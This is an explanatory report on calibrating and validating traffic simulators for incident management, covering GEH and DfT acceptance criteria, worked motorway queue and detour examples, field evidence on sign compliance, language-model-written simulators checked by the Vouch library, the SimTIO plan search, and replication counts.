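- At least 95% of the simulated values must lie within $1.96\sigma$ of the chosen day's values. With fewer than 20 intervals, one value may fall outside.
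- At least two thirds must lie within $1\sigma$, including those for two critical intervals. For travel times, these are the two worst intervals that are not next to each other.
- The average error, ignoring its direction, must not exceed the average difference between the chosen day and the other days in the group.
- The average error with its sign, so that overestimates and underestimates cancel, must not exceed a third of that difference.

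Wunderlich and colleagues illustrate these rules with an invented city, 12 similar mornings and 17 departure times. One simulated travel time falls outside the wide band, which the first rule allows, and 14 of the 17 fall inside the narrow one. The average error is 1.1 minutes, below the limit of 1.84. But the simulated trips are on average 1.0 minute too long, which exceeds the limit of 0.61 minutes for a consistent error. So the model fails, and the analyst has to keep adjusting it.

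A model can have this kind of bias even when its overall accuracy is high. *A SUMO-Based Digital Twin for Evaluation of Conventional and Electric Vehicle Networks* (2025) reports a simulation of Ireland's M50 motorway that reproduced average speeds with 93.1% accuracy, but the simulated speeds were consistently too low. If a control room used a model with that bias, the baseline run could show congestion that wasn't there, and operators could credit a plan with relieving it.

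The Department for Transport wants calibration and validation to use two independent sets of data. In a microscopic model, every flow entering the network should be within 5% of the observed flow. Journey times should be within 15% of the observed times and also within 60 seconds of them. For flows leaving the network, the test is the GEH statistic, named after the transport planner Geoffrey E. Havers:

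$$\text{GEH}=\sqrt{\frac{2(M-C)^2}{M+C}}$$

Here $M$ is the modelled hourly flow and $C$ the counted one. At least 85% of the exit flows should have a GEH below 5. The statistic tolerates larger percentage errors on quiet roads than on busy ones. For example, a modelled flow of 56 cars an hour passes against a count of 100, an error of 44%, but the lowest flow that passes against a count of 3,500 is 3,211, an error of about 8%. Both flows have to be hourly, because using 15-minute values halves the GEH and could pass a model that should fail.

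GEH also doesn't account for errors in the count, because it only compares the simulated flow with the counted flow. If 1,000 cars pass and a camera detector counts 820, a model adjusted to produce 820 gets a perfect GEH of 0.

### A model that passes with the wrong queue

Suppose 3,500 cars an hour want to use a motorway, the model has 3,300, and a crash cuts capacity to 3,000. The model passes the GEH test:

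$$\text{GEH}=\sqrt{\frac{2(3300-3500)^2}{3300+3500}}=\sqrt{\frac{80000}{6800}}\approx 3.4$$

The real queue grows by 3,500 − 3,000 = 500 cars an hour, while the simulated one grows by 3,300 − 3,000 = 300. An error of about 6% in demand causes a 40% error in the queue's growth because only demand above capacity adds to the queue.

The simulator's error in delay is even larger. Suppose the crash clears after one hour and the road can then carry 6,000 cars an hour. The real queue of 500 cars shrinks by 2,500 an hour and clears in 12 minutes, while the simulated queue of 300 shrinks by 2,700 an hour and clears in under 7. The total delay is 300 vehicle-hours in reality and 167 in the simulation, so the simulated figure is 44% too low.

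This model would fail the British 5% rule for entry flows, since 3,300 cars an hour is 5.7% below the actual 3,500. A model with 3,325 would pass, even though its queue would grow by only 325 cars an hour instead of 500. Testing the exit flow wouldn't reveal the error, because 3,000 cars an hour pass the crash in both the simulation and reality while the queue lasts, so a detector beyond the crash would give a GEH of 0.

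Comparing a plan with a baseline run removes part of the error. Suppose a plan diverts 200 cars an hour while the crash lasts, and demand then stays at the lower level until the queue clears. If we ignore any delay on the detour, the real delay falls from 300 to 167 vehicle-hours and the simulated delay from 167 to 52. The simulated saving of 115 vehicle-hours is reasonably close to the real saving of 133, but the simulated delay falls by 69% and the real delay by only 44%.

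Acceptance rules that set a fixed limit don't have this protection. If a rule requires the queue to stop growing, a plan that diverts 300 cars an hour will pass because no queue forms in the simulator, even though the real queue still grows by 200 cars an hour.

The Department for Transport warns that a model can meet its validation criteria and still be unfit for a particular purpose. It recommends varying the weaker parts of a model to see whether the conclusion holds. In this example, an analyst could repeat the runs with demand at 3,300, 3,500 and 3,700 and pass the plan only if it meets the rule each time.

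### When the crash takes longer to clear

An operator has to predict how long an incident will last, while an analyst simulating a past day can look up when the road was clear again. Calibrating the simulator on past days therefore can't show how well a control room estimates duration. An average such as Maryland's 33 minutes is a poor guide to how long a particular crash will last.

An error in the crash duration can reverse the ranking of two plans. For example, suppose true demand on the same motorway is 3,500 cars an hour, and capacity is 3,000 during the crash and 6,000 afterwards. Plan A puts a message on a sign, which diverts 200 cars an hour until the crash clears and delays each of them by 3 minutes. Plan B sends crews to set up a full detour, which diverts 500 cars an hour and prevents a queue, but delays each diverted car by 6 minutes. Once set up, the detour stays in place for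 an hour.

For Plan A, the queue grows by 300 cars an hour for $T$ hours. When the message goes off, demand returns to 3,500 and the queue shrinks by 2,500 an hour. Adding the time lost on the detour gives a total delay of

$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot 300T\left(T+\frac{300T}{2500}\right)+200T\cdot\frac{3}{60}=168T^2+10T \text{ vehicle-hours}$$

Plan B adds 500 × 6/60 = 50 vehicle-hours for any crash that clears within the hour, because drivers keep taking the detour after the motorway reopens.

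| Time until the crash clears | Plan A, vehicle-hours | Plan B, vehicle-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 22 | 50 |
| 30 minutes | 47 | 50 |
| 45 minutes | 102 | 50 |
| 60 minutes | 178 | 50 |

If the operator enters 20 minutes as the time needed to clear the crash, the simulator recommends Plan A. If clearing the crash then takes 45 minutes, Plan A causes twice the delay of Plan B, so the recommendation is wrong even if every other input is exact.

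The two plans perform equally well at 31 minutes. That figure is more useful to an operator than a ranking based on a single guess at the duration, because the crew at the scene may be able to tell whether the job will take more or less than half an hour. To find it, the control room has to simulate each plan for several durations, which multiplies the number of runs. Incident databases that store the times of notification, arrival and clearance can supply a realistic range of durations and let a control room compare its past estimates with what happened.

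### Errors measured in live systems

Some control rooms have run traffic forecasts live. FHWA's *Integrated Modeling for Road Condition Prediction* evaluates a prototype that operators in Kansas City had access to during the winters of 2018–2019 and 2019–2020. FHWA began the project in 2015 to combine live and archived data with several forecasting models, including a traffic simulation called TrEPS and a machine learning model that predicted speeds.

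The simulated speeds were inaccurate on several of the dates the evaluators examined. TrEPS was sensitive to missing or wrong inputs, including changed speed limits, road works and faulty detector data. The machine-learning model was often within about 5 mph of the detector readings and handled road works on Interstate 435 better, though it too was occasionally off by as much as 20 mph. Both models' forecasts had periods with errors of up to 20 mph in either direction. The machine-learning model's shorter forecasts tended to be more accurate than its longer ones.

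An error of 20 mph is large compared with the effects a check is supposed to detect. A mile takes 60 seconds at 60 mph and 90 seconds at 40 mph. The hypothetical plan for the Bay Area crash saved 35 seconds per vehicle, so a forecast that is off by 20 mph over little more than a mile can produce a travel-time error as large as the plan's whole benefit. Comparing the plan with a baseline run would cancel some of that error, but how much is unknown because the evaluation tested forecasts of speed, not of a plan's effects.

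A forecast also needs to allow for the time it takes to run. According to Aimsun's *NEVFMA Network Emissions / Vehicle Flow Management*, the company's microscopic simulation for San Diego forecast the next 60 minutes in under 5 minutes. In the motorway example, the real queue grows by 42 cars in 5 minutes. If the forecast doesn't include this growth, the operator will compare plans for a queue shorter than the real one.

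Tennessee decided against live microscopic simulation for its Interstate 24 corridor. Castro and Barbour (2025), in *ATCMTD Final Report for the TDOT Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support System (DSS)*, give three reasons: it costs more, it takes minutes where the state's AI system takes seconds, and it needs a detailed model of each corridor that someone has to keep calibrated as conditions change. The Kansas City results suggest what happens when the model isn't updated for road works or a new speed limit.

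A control room that runs a live simulator can test it during the incident. Staff start a run from the traffic of 15 minutes ago, with no plan applied, and compare the queue it predicts for now with the one that cameras and detectors show. Fifteen minutes after the motorway crash, for example, the simulator might show a queue of 75 cars while the cameras show 125. The operator then knows that the simulated demand is too low or the simulated capacity too high, and can have the error corrected before comparing plans. The Department for Transport recommends a similar comparison of queues over time for planning models, but sets no fixed pass mark.

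## Predicting the effect of a measure that has no record

Comparing a simulated queue with a real one tests whether the simulator reproduces existing traffic. An operator considering a detour needs to know how traffic would respond to an intervention, a deliberate change such as closing a lane or posting a message. Two simulators that produce the same results for ordinary traffic can still predict different effects for the same intervention.

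Suppose 4,000 cars an hour approach a motorway exit, and on every recorded day 10% of them leave there. In model A, those drivers live nearby, so the share is fixed. In model B, all drivers compare travel times, and the exit is normally quicker for 10% of them. Both models match the record exactly, with 400 cars leaving and 3,600 carrying on. Then a crash beyond the exit cuts capacity to 3,000 cars an hour. In model A, 3,600 cars an hour still head towards the crash, so the queue grows by 600 an hour. In model B, more drivers leave as the delay grows, and the queue stops growing once 25% leave. Neither calibration nor more data from ordinary days would help an analyst choose between the models, because both already fit such data perfectly.

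### A program that passed by ignoring its input

*Reproducing History Is Not Enough* (Abdul-Muumin, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this problem affects simulators written by language models. The simulators covered manufacturing, IT operations, a pharmacy and loan applications, but not traffic, so applying the findings to traffic is an inference.

The usual test of such a program is a history check, which runs it on recorded inputs and compares the results with what happened. In the loan records, every applicant took exactly one day to complete a form. One program ignored the recorded durations and used a constant of one day, yet it reproduced every outcome in all four recorded runs. When an applicant's time was changed to one second, the program still counted a full day, which also made its results wrong for other applicants waiting for the same staff. A traffic model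 would have the same fault if its drivers always aimed for 65 mph on a road where the limit had always been 65. It could match every recorded speed but would predict no effect from lowering the limit.

The team built a library called Vouch that decides, for each question, whether to release the program's answer. It works in four steps:

1. A language model turns the question into a structured change: what changes, for which case, by how much and when. Ordinary code rejects the request if it names something that doesn't exist, such as an unknown group of workers.
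2. The program must reproduce the recorded run exactly.
3. Vouch makes small changes of the same kind and compares the output before and after. For example, it adds an hour of work for a different applicant. That applicant's results have to change, and nothing may change before the extra hour takes effect. If the question makes a worker unavailable from 8:00 to 12:00, no task may start with that worker during those hours.
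4. Vouch stores each failure and withholds later answers that depend on the same kind of change to the same target. It reuses a pass only for the same recorded run.

Vouch doesn't require the correct answer, because each test checks a relation between two runs. It releases an answer only if at least one test that used the changed input passed and none failed.

The main comparison used 62 programs written by two Claude models, Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and 7,056 program-question pairs. The correct answers came from reference simulators that were written and checked separately.

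| Check | Pairs with an answer released | Wrong answers released |
|---|---|---|
| The platforms' own checks | 90.0% | 277 |
| History check | 85.1% | 207 |
| History check and general tests | 84.9% | 205 |
| Vouch | 80.1% | 5 |

Varying inputs at random caught almost nothing (third row). The tests had to match the change in the question. Of the 277 wrong answers, 195 were to questions that changed the routing probabilities, which had never varied in the records. In one question, 30% of loan applications went one way at a decision point and 70% went the other. Six programs gave the recorded finishing time of about 13 hours, while the correct answer was about 57 hours. In traffic, the nearest equivalent to a routing probability is the share of drivers who turn off at an exit.

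Vouch also withheld 430 of the 6,075 correct answers. Nearly all of its advantage over the history check came from one of the three platforms. On another, where a coding agent wrote the simulators, there were no wrong answers to catch.

Using Haiku to judge the answers worked less well than Vouch. With the same number of answers released, 1.1% of those Haiku accepted were wrong, compared with 0.2% for Vouch. Another Haiku judge could run the program before deciding, but did so in only 41.8% of cases. Sonnet accepted no wrong answers, but its sample of 101 pairs contained at most four wrong answers.

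Abdul-Muumin and colleagues also changed the rules of the loan and pharmacy processes by adding one worker to a group. Without further checks, 47.1% of the programs' answers were then wrong. Every program failed the history check under the new rules, so Vouch released nothing. A simpler method kept a program's answer only if a language model reached the same answer by reading the documents. It answered 47.4% of the questions, all correctly.

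A control room could face the same situation on the first morning of new road works, when its calibrated model no longer fits the road. Withholding every result would be safe, but the operator would have no simulation to consult.

### Testing a lane closure

Vouch's tests need some changes to work for traffic. No traffic simulator reproduces a real day exactly, so the history check has to allow some error. Written rules also can't determine the right answer to each question, as they do in the loan process, because they don't determine what drivers will do.

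Suppose a three-lane motorway carries 4,500 cars an hour at 100 km/h, and a plan closes the left lane for half an hour from 5 pm. An analyst runs SUMO with and without the closure, using the same trips and random seed, and an ordinary program compares the two runs.

- Before 5 pm, every car should be in the same place in both runs. If not, the simulated drivers may be reacting to a closure they can't know about yet. This can happen if someone calculated their routes on a map that already included it.
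- From 5 pm, no car may enter the closed stretch of the left lane.
- Flow past the closure should fall to what two lanes can carry. At 1,900 cars an hour per lane, that is 3,800, so the queue grows by 700 cars an hour. If queued cars move at 20 km/h, the queue should reach a detector 500 metres upstream after about six minutes.
- Closing a lane on an empty side road should change nothing on the motorway.

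The expected result depends on demand. At 2 am, with 1,500 cars an hour, two lanes are enough and the closure should barely affect the flow. A test that always required a queue would reject a correct model. Abdul-Muumin and colleagues included questions in which a valid change doesn't affect the outcome. Most of the correct answers that Vouch withheld because it had no usable test were to these questions.

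Once the runs diverge after 5 pm, a shared seed no longer keeps the random draws comparable. The team solved this by tying each random number to a particular case and decision. In a detour simulation, each driver could get a fixed number between 0 and 1 and take the detour if that number is below the assumed share of drivers who do so. Raising the share from 15% to 20% then adds the drivers with numbers between 0.15 and 0.20 and changes no one else's choice.

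None of these tests can show that 15% is the right figure for the share of drivers who follow a sign, because a model that assumes 5% and one that assumes 50% could both pass.

### How many drivers follow the sign

Some of the most detailed field evidence comes from Virginia, which put up 33 permanent signs in 2025 to mark detours around Staunton. *Emergency Routing Signs Pilot on the I-81 Corridor in the Staunton Area* (Zhao and Lan, 2026) examines how drivers used them. On October 22, 2025, a truck crash closed both northbound lanes of Interstate 81. Electronic signs directed drivers to leave at Exit 220 and follow Emergency Route C, a 13.7-mile loop that takes about 15 minutes in normal traffic.

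Between 4 and 5 pm, 28% of trips through the area used Route C. About 47% took a shorter route on Frontier Drive, a local road, probably because navigation apps suggested it. The detour became active only at 4:26 pm, so the 28% includes time before the signs were in use. From 5 to 6 pm, Route C was no longer among the main routes because the queue and congested ramps made it hard to reach. From 6 to 7 pm, its share was 36%, although Virginia had already lifted the detour. Travel time and access seem to explain this pattern better than whether drivers obeyed the signs, and a simulation with a constant 28% would not reproduce it.

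Crews directing traffic may influence drivers' route choice more than signs do. After a 2023 crash on the same stretch, 26% of trips followed the designated route in the first hour and over 51% did in the next, while crews were directing traffic near the exit. These shares come from a few incidents and from connected-vehicle data whose coverage of the area is unknown. Zhao and Lan also couldn't separate the effect of the signs from that of navigation apps. Edara, Sun and colleagues likewise found a significant rise in flow on the detour route during a full freeway closure in a rural area, but a full closure leaves drivers little choice.

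Most incidents leave at least one lane open, and messages about them seem to have a smaller effect. *Effectiveness of Variable Message Signs on Utah Roadways* (2025) compared traffic at 32 exits during eight crashes with traffic on the same weekday a week earlier or later, and reported an 18% rise in diversion (95% confidence interval 12 to 24%). The rise is relative to the usual diversion rate, so if 10% of drivers normally leave at an exit, a message raises the share to about 11.8%.

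The hypothetical plan for the Bay Area crash assumed that 15% of drivers would follow its detour message. The Utah result gives little support for that, although most of the Utah messages didn't name a route. The researchers also chose crashes with very long delays, so the effect may differ when delays are shorter. One earlier field study they review found that 20% of vehicles took a recommended route, based on three hours of observation over two nights. Another found no significant effect on diversion.

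The wording of a message also affects how many drivers divert. *The verbiage in variable message signs and traffic diversion during crash incidents* cites field data from China in which the detour rate rose by 10 to 12% when a sign reported "heavy" instead of "moderate" congestion. A simulator that represents a message only as a fixed share of diverting drivers cannot calculate this effect.

Winter warnings advising drivers to slow down had almost no effect in a Utah study of 1.4 million vehicle speeds in three canyons. After adjustment for weather and traffic, drivers went 0.23 mph faster with the message on. Two earlier studies measured reductions of 0.6 to 0.75 mph. In SUMO, lowering the limit from 65 to 45 mph slows free-flowing cars by about 20 mph. Drivers probably obey an enforced limit more than they follow advice, but the Utah study did not test this because it left out the canyon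 with variable speed limits. An analyst should repeat the simulation with drivers who mostly ignore the lower limit before crediting it with any benefit.

### A detour that passes at 20% and fails at 15%

Zhao and Lan estimated how the queue on Interstate 81 depends on the share of drivers who take the detour. They used a demand of 1,918 vehicles an hour, of which 866 get past the crash, so without a detour the queue grows by 1,052 an hour. The detour starts after 10 minutes. If a share $c$ of drivers takes it, the queue after $t$ hours is

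$$Q(t)=1052\,t-1918\,c\left(t-\tfrac{1}{6}\right)$$

Zhao and Lan's calculation fits 200 queued vehicles into each mile of lane, or 400 per mile on the two northbound lanes. Suppose an acceptance rule requires the queue to stay clear of Exit 220, where the detour begins. The exit is about two miles before the crash, so the limit is 800 vehicles. The 60-minute figures below are theirs, and the 90-minute figures extend the same calculation.

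| Share taking the detour | Queue after 60 minutes | Result | Queue after 90 minutes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 2.03 miles | Fails | 2.99 miles | Fails |
| 20% | 1.83 miles | Passes | 2.67 miles | Fails |
| 28% | 1.51 miles | Passes | 2.15 miles | Fails |
| 35% | 1.23 miles | Passes | 1.71 miles | Passes |

For a one-hour closure, the plan passes if at least 16% of drivers take the detour. For a 90-minute closure, it needs just over 30%, more than the share observed in the first hour of the October crash. The 16% threshold is about 300 cars an hour, which an operator could compare with the extra traffic on the exit ramp once the signs are on.

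By 4:26 pm, 25 minutes after the first report, the real queue had passed Exit 217, about five miles before the crash. The formula gives only 1.1 miles for that time without a detour. Part of the difference may arise because the calculation has 866 vehicles an hour passing the crash, although both lanes were shut until 5:48 pm. With the real queue that long, the plan would have failed the rule before the detour started.

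The fixed share causes another error. The formula still sends 28% of drivers along the detour after the queue has covered the exit, whereas in October drivers stopped using the route when they couldn't easily reach it. A better model would make the share depend on the queue and travel times, but it would need evidence about how drivers respond to both.

The calculation also leaves out delay on other roads. Zhao and Lan estimated separately that drivers who chose their own way through Staunton caused 224 vehicle-hours of delay for local traffic. A simulation that divides drivers into those who stay on the motorway and those who follow the signs omits this third group, although it was the largest in the first hour.

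### Simulated drivers that learn or reason

One possible remedy is to replace the fixed rules for simulated drivers with models trained on recorded trajectories. Many of these models reproduce the variety of real driving better than simple rules do. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) reviews these methods, mainly for testing automated vehicles. It describes a "causality gap" between the recordings, which show what drivers did in the situations that occurred, and the simulation, which has to predict what they would do if something were different. None of the methods it reviews guarantees correct predictions after such a change.

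Many common tests of learned driver models measure how far a predicted path lies from the recorded one, so they too check the model against past traffic and don't show whether it can predict the effect of an untried measure. According to Rahmani and colleagues, these scores correlate poorly with how well the models perform in an interactive simulation, and models with excellent scores can drive unsafely once other vehicles react to them. The recordings also come mostly from ordinary driving in a few cities and include few conflicts or near misses. SUMO and other widely used simulators still rely mainly on rule-based drivers, partly because safety engineers find them easier to predict and interpret.

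The review proposes collecting data from deliberate interventions, such as having automated vehicles test how people respond. Traffic agencies already produce similar data whenever they switch on a sign. But operators post messages when traffic is bad, and drivers leave congested roads even without a message. In the Utah study, a 10% drop in speed was associated with a 7.8% rise in the diversion rate, apart from any effect of the message. A model trained on such records without allowing for congestion would overestimate the sign's effect by including diversions that congestion caused.

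For detours, how drivers choose a route matters more than how they steer or brake. *GATSim* (Liu, Li and Ma, 2025) uses language models to make such choices. Each simulated traveller has a written profile, such as a 34-year-old barista who works from 7:00 to 16:00. The model plans the traveller's day, revises the plan on the way and stores experiences for later days. In principle, the traveller could read the text of a sign, so a change from "moderate" to "heavy" congestion could affect the simulation without anyone choosing a new share of drivers who take the detour.

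There is little evidence that GATSim's simulated travellers behave like real ones. A language model judged them competitive with human annotators who played the same roles, so the comparison used no observed trips. The test network had 13 nodes and two metro lines, and the system simplified traffic to queues on each road. Each traveller required about one million tokens (the word fragments that language models process) per simulated day, so a day with 4,000 drivers would require about four billion tokens.

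Liu and colleagues also list the travellers' mistakes. On the first simulated day, one traveller recalled that an avenue had been "consistently congested", though it had never used it. Others planned routes that didn't exist or tried to avoid congestion that wasn't on their way. The larger of two models tested made more reasonable plans, so newer models may avoid many of these errors.

The simulated travellers also reacted too readily to announced events and rarely turned down a proposal from family or friends, even when their profiles gave them different personalities. The team attributes this to language models being trained as helpful assistants. If the travellers followed road signs just as readily, too many would take the detour and the plan would look better than it is. An analyst could test for this by simulating the October crash in Virginia and checking whether the share on Route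 C follows the observed pattern of 28%, almost none and 36%. A match would still be evidence from only one incident, and reports of that incident might have been in the language model's training data.

### Whether such a model can be validated at all

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, argue that no one can show a model of a natural system to be true. Such systems are open, meaning that things outside the model can affect the outcome and nobody fully knows the inputs. Their example is a person who says, "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home." It rains, but the person goes out because of a death in the family. The statement was honest but incomplete. Road traffic is also an open system, since a stadium may empty early or an app may send thousands of drivers down a side street.

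A successful prediction doesn't prove that a model is correct either. Several different models can produce the observed result, as models A and B did at the motorway exit, and two errors in one model can cancel each other out. In the motorway example, a simulator with too little demand and too little capacity could show the right queue and still misjudge a plan that reopens a lane.

Oreskes and colleagues add that modellers usually have to adjust a calibrated model again when they compare it with a second set of data, so the test becomes more calibration. They also cite a review of five studies that checked earlier predictions, mostly about groundwater. None of the models had predicted accurately, though models of this kind had often matched past data well. Either the modellers had misunderstood the system or conditions had changed in ways they hadn't foreseen.

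Rykiel (1996), writing about ecological models, found that some modellers considered validation essential, some considered it impossible, and some held that a model can only be invalidated. The last view fits the lane-closure tests well, because a failure shows that something is wrong, but a pass leaves many possible errors untested.

A common reply is that a model only has to be good enough for a particular purpose. A traffic simulator doesn't have to be true in every respect to show which of two detours causes less delay. Oreskes and colleagues object that someone still has to decide what counts as good enough. That objection is fair when the standard is vague, but it is weaker when the standard is stated in terms that can be checked, such as whether cameras show the queue staying clear of Exit 220 for an hour.

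By the same argument, nobody can verify any scientific hypothesis, so it gives no special reason to distrust traffic models. According to the paper, observations can still confirm a model by degrees, and more numerous and more varied observations make it more likely to be sound. A record of how traffic responded to past detours would therefore add more support for a traffic model than another month of data from ordinary weekdays.

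They still recommend using models to explore "what if" questions and to find out which unknowns most need measuring. Bokulich and Oreskes (2017), in *Models in the Geosciences*, call modelling central and indispensable to the geosciences. The 16% threshold for the Virginia detour is a result of this kind, because it doesn't depend on knowing how many drivers will comply and it shows the operator what to count.

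Traffic forecasts are easier to check than forecasts for the nuclear waste sites that concerned Oreskes and colleagues, because an operator can compare them with the real queue within the hour. But evidence about any one measure builds up slowly. On the stretch of Interstate 81 with the new signs, Virginia activated a detour for only six incidents between January 2023 and January 2026, three of them before the signs went up.

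## Choosing a plan by its simulated results

Operators need a rule for choosing among several candidate plans, and it has to work on simulated figures that change with the random seed. *SimTIO*, from September 2026, gives such a rule in full, along with the search that produces the candidates.

### How SimTIO searches for a plan

SimTIO first runs SUMO on the unchanged road network to find the worst bottlenecks. It gives every edge, SUMO's term for a stretch of road between two junctions, a score:

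$$C = 0.35(1-r) + 0.25\,\phi(\rho;35) + 0.20\,\phi(\sigma;30) + 0.10\,\phi(L;300) + 0.10\,\phi(W;300)$$

Here $r$ is the ratio of actual speed to permitted speed, $\rho$ is density, $\sigma$ is occupancy, $L$ is time loss, and $W$ is waiting time. The function $\phi(x;h)$ is $x/h$, capped at 1. Suppose cars on an edge drive at 40% of the permitted speed, with a density of 28, an occupancy of 15, a time loss of 600 seconds and a waiting time of 150 seconds. The score is 0.21 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.66.

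The ten edges with the highest scores become the target. The list stays fixed for the whole search, so a plan can't appear to work by moving the congestion to edges that nobody is watching. The search can then spend at most seven simulations:

1. A program draws three actions at random. One retimes a traffic signal. Another lowers the speed limit on a corridor, closes an edge or makes it one-way. The last reroutes 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the cars that use a chosen edge. The program checks that every junction and edge exists, and SUMO runs each action separately.
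2. The system keeps up to two of the best results. For each, a language model with a specialist prompt reads the simulated figures and picks one change from a list of permitted ones, such as cutting the speed limit by 20% instead of 10%. SUMO runs the revised actions.
3. A program combines compatible actions into pairs, and SUMO runs up to two of them. Each pair needs its own simulation because two helpful actions can interfere with each other.
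4. A fixed rule compares all the results with the baseline run and chooses a plan or none.

The language model can only pick from a list, which leaves little room for the encoding errors that are more likely in free-text plans. It does not write the first actions or judge the results.

### The acceptance rule

Let $L_T$ be the total time loss on the ten target edges, $L_N$ the time loss on the edges next to them, and $D$ the mean time loss per vehicle across the network. $Q$ is the share of trips completed and $H$ the number of teleports. A superscript 0 marks the baseline run. A plan must meet all of these conditions:

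- $L_T \le 0.99\,L_T^0$: bottleneck time loss falls by at least 1%.
- $D \le 1.01\,D^0$: network delay rises by at most 1%.
- $L_N \le 1.05\,L_N^0$: neighbouring time loss rises by at most 5%.
- $Q \ge Q^0$: no throughput is lost.
- $H \le H^0$: there are no added teleports, which can hide gridlock or even a collision.

The plan must also keep every trip and leave its origin and destination unchanged. Among the plans that pass, the rule picks the one with the lowest bottleneck time loss. If none passes, it does nothing.

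A hypothetical set of results shows how the rule works. The figures are changes from the baseline.

| Candidate | Bottleneck time loss | Network delay | Neighbouring time loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer green at one junction | −6% | −2.0% | +1% | Passes |
| Two signals retimed with a lower speed limit | −9% | +0.8% | +4% | Passes and wins |
| Half the traffic rerouted | −15% | +0.5% | +8% | Fails |

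The winning plan makes the average trip slightly slower, although another acceptable plan would have made it faster. Similarly, in 4 of 15 cases in SimTIO's tests, another acceptable option was at least as good as the one the rule selected on bottleneck time loss, network delay, carbon dioxide and mean speed, and better on at least one of them.

The tolerances also allow a plan to concentrate delay on a few drivers. In the network for Troy, New York, 2,400 trips are delayed by about 100 seconds each, so a 1% rise in network delay adds about 2,400 seconds in total. A plan could add 24 seconds to the trips of 100 drivers on a street two junctions away and still pass, because the neighbouring condition covers only adjacent edges. Operators could set a separate limit for each street they want to protect, as the hypothetical Bay Area rule did for detour streets.

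In the Athens study, part of the fall in delay probably came from moving travellers off the corridor. SimTIO requires a plan to keep trips, so it would reject one that got its gain by deleting them. The throughput condition is a weaker check, because each simulation continues until every vehicle has arrived, and the share of completed trips should be 100% with or without the plan. During an incident, counting the trips completed within the hour would be a stricter test.

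### Results in fifteen cases

The main test used the language model GPT-5.6 Luna and covered 15 cases, with three sets of trips on the road networks of each of five US cities. The team did not calibrate the synthetic demand to traffic counts, so the results apply to searching for plans in a simulator, not to real traffic in those cities.

The team compared the language-model method with two methods that used no language model but had the same limit of seven simulations and the same acceptance rule. Random search drew up to five actions at random and then tried up to two pairs of actions. A fixed heuristic aimed its speed and rerouting actions at the worst bottleneck and its signal actions at the nearest traffic light.

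| Method | Cases with an acceptable plan | Bottleneck time loss | Network delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 13 of 15 (86.7%) | −9.18% | −2.78% |
| Random search | 11 of 15 (73.3%) | −9.00% | −3.03% |
| Fixed heuristic | 12 of 15 (80.0%) | −9.60% | −2.69% |

The language model found an acceptable plan in only two more cases than random search and one more than the heuristic. The differences in bottleneck time loss were not statistically significant (p = 0.407 against random search and p = 0.639 against the heuristic). The heuristic beat the language model in nine of the 15 cases.

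The results varied widely across cases. Bottleneck time loss fell by 9.18% on average, with a standard deviation of 10.18 percentage points. Manhattan accounts for much of the average. Its bottleneck time loss fell by 21.3% and its network delay by 10.7%. In the other four cities, network delay fell by only 0.8% on average.

Ten of the 13 plans that the language-model version chose came from the later stages of the search. Six were refined actions and four were pairs. This shows that searching further helped, but not that the language model chose the refinements well, because the team did not test a version that started from the same actions and picked refinements at random.

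The stronger result is that only 35.1% of the candidates simulated in the language-model version met the rule, even though a program had already confirmed that all of them were valid. If the simulator is roughly right, an operator who applied such actions without simulating them would often gain nothing or make traffic worse elsewhere. No rerouting action won on its own, which is a reason for caution about incident plans that depend on detours, though these networks had no crash to detour around.

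*SimTIO* reports no rerun of the chosen plans on fresh random seeds. The three sets of trips don't substitute for one, because the system searched for a new plan on each set. Every reported gain therefore comes from the same simulation the rule used to choose the plan, so part of the gain may be due to luck.

### How many replications a comparison needs

Results can vary widely between runs that differ only in their random seeds. The Federal Highway Administration's *Appendix B* (2004), a guide to confidence intervals for traffic simulations, shows six such runs of one freeway interchange. By the end, mean speeds ranged from 20 to 26 mph, a spread of about 25%, and simulating a longer period did not reduce the spread. A spread of that size across six runs suggests a standard deviation of roughly 10%.

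Suppose the simulated delay under a plan has a standard deviation of 12% of its mean, and the control room wants to know the mean to within 5% with 95% confidence. The number of replications needed is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 12}{5}\right)^2 \approx 22.1$$

which means 23 runs. Since the margin shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs, a margin of 2.5% would take 89. Five runs, the number in the Bay Area example, give a margin of about 15%, as large as that plan's whole simulated gain on the freeway.

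The standard deviation is unknown before any runs. Wunderlich and colleagues recommend estimating it from four pilot runs and replacing 1.96 with 3.182, because four runs give only a rough estimate. In their example, travel time averages 32.7 minutes with a standard deviation of 1.46 minutes, and a 5% margin requires nine runs. If the standard deviation were 12% of the mean, the same formula would give 59 runs.

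If the formula for the number of runs calls for more than 20, the analyst should find out why the model is so unstable instead of simply doing them all, since the cause may be a coding error or unrealistic gridlock. In Texas, TxDOT's *Number of Simulation Runs* gives a general minimum of 10 runs and a cap of 25 per project. The formula also assumes roughly normal results, but *What Statistics Suggest about Required Runs for Simulating Signalized Intersection Delays*, which examined 55 simulated junctions in Missouri, found that average delay doesn't always follow a normal distribution.

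Running the simulation more times reduces only the noise from its random numbers. Wunderlich and colleagues consider that noise less important than differences in demand, weather and incidents. If the control room has entered the wrong demand, 23 runs will give a precise but wrong estimate of the delay.

### Common random numbers

An operator choosing between two plans needs the difference between their simulated delays. If the runs are independent, this difference is noisier than either delay. Common random numbers reduce the noise by giving both runs the same random inputs, so that an aggressive driver who enters the motorway at 5:03 pm in one run does so in the other. Both delays then tend to be high or low together, and much of the variation cancels out in the difference.

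If each delay has a standard deviation $\sigma$ and the correlation between them is $\rho$, the standard deviation of the difference is $\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$. With $\sigma$ = 12% and a margin of 5%, the formula gives these numbers:

| Correlation between paired runs | Standard deviation of the difference | Pairs of runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.0% | 45 |
| 0.5 | 12.0% | 23 |
| 0.9 | 5.4% | 5 |

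(With as few as five pairs, 1.96 is slightly too small, and the true requirement is about seven.)

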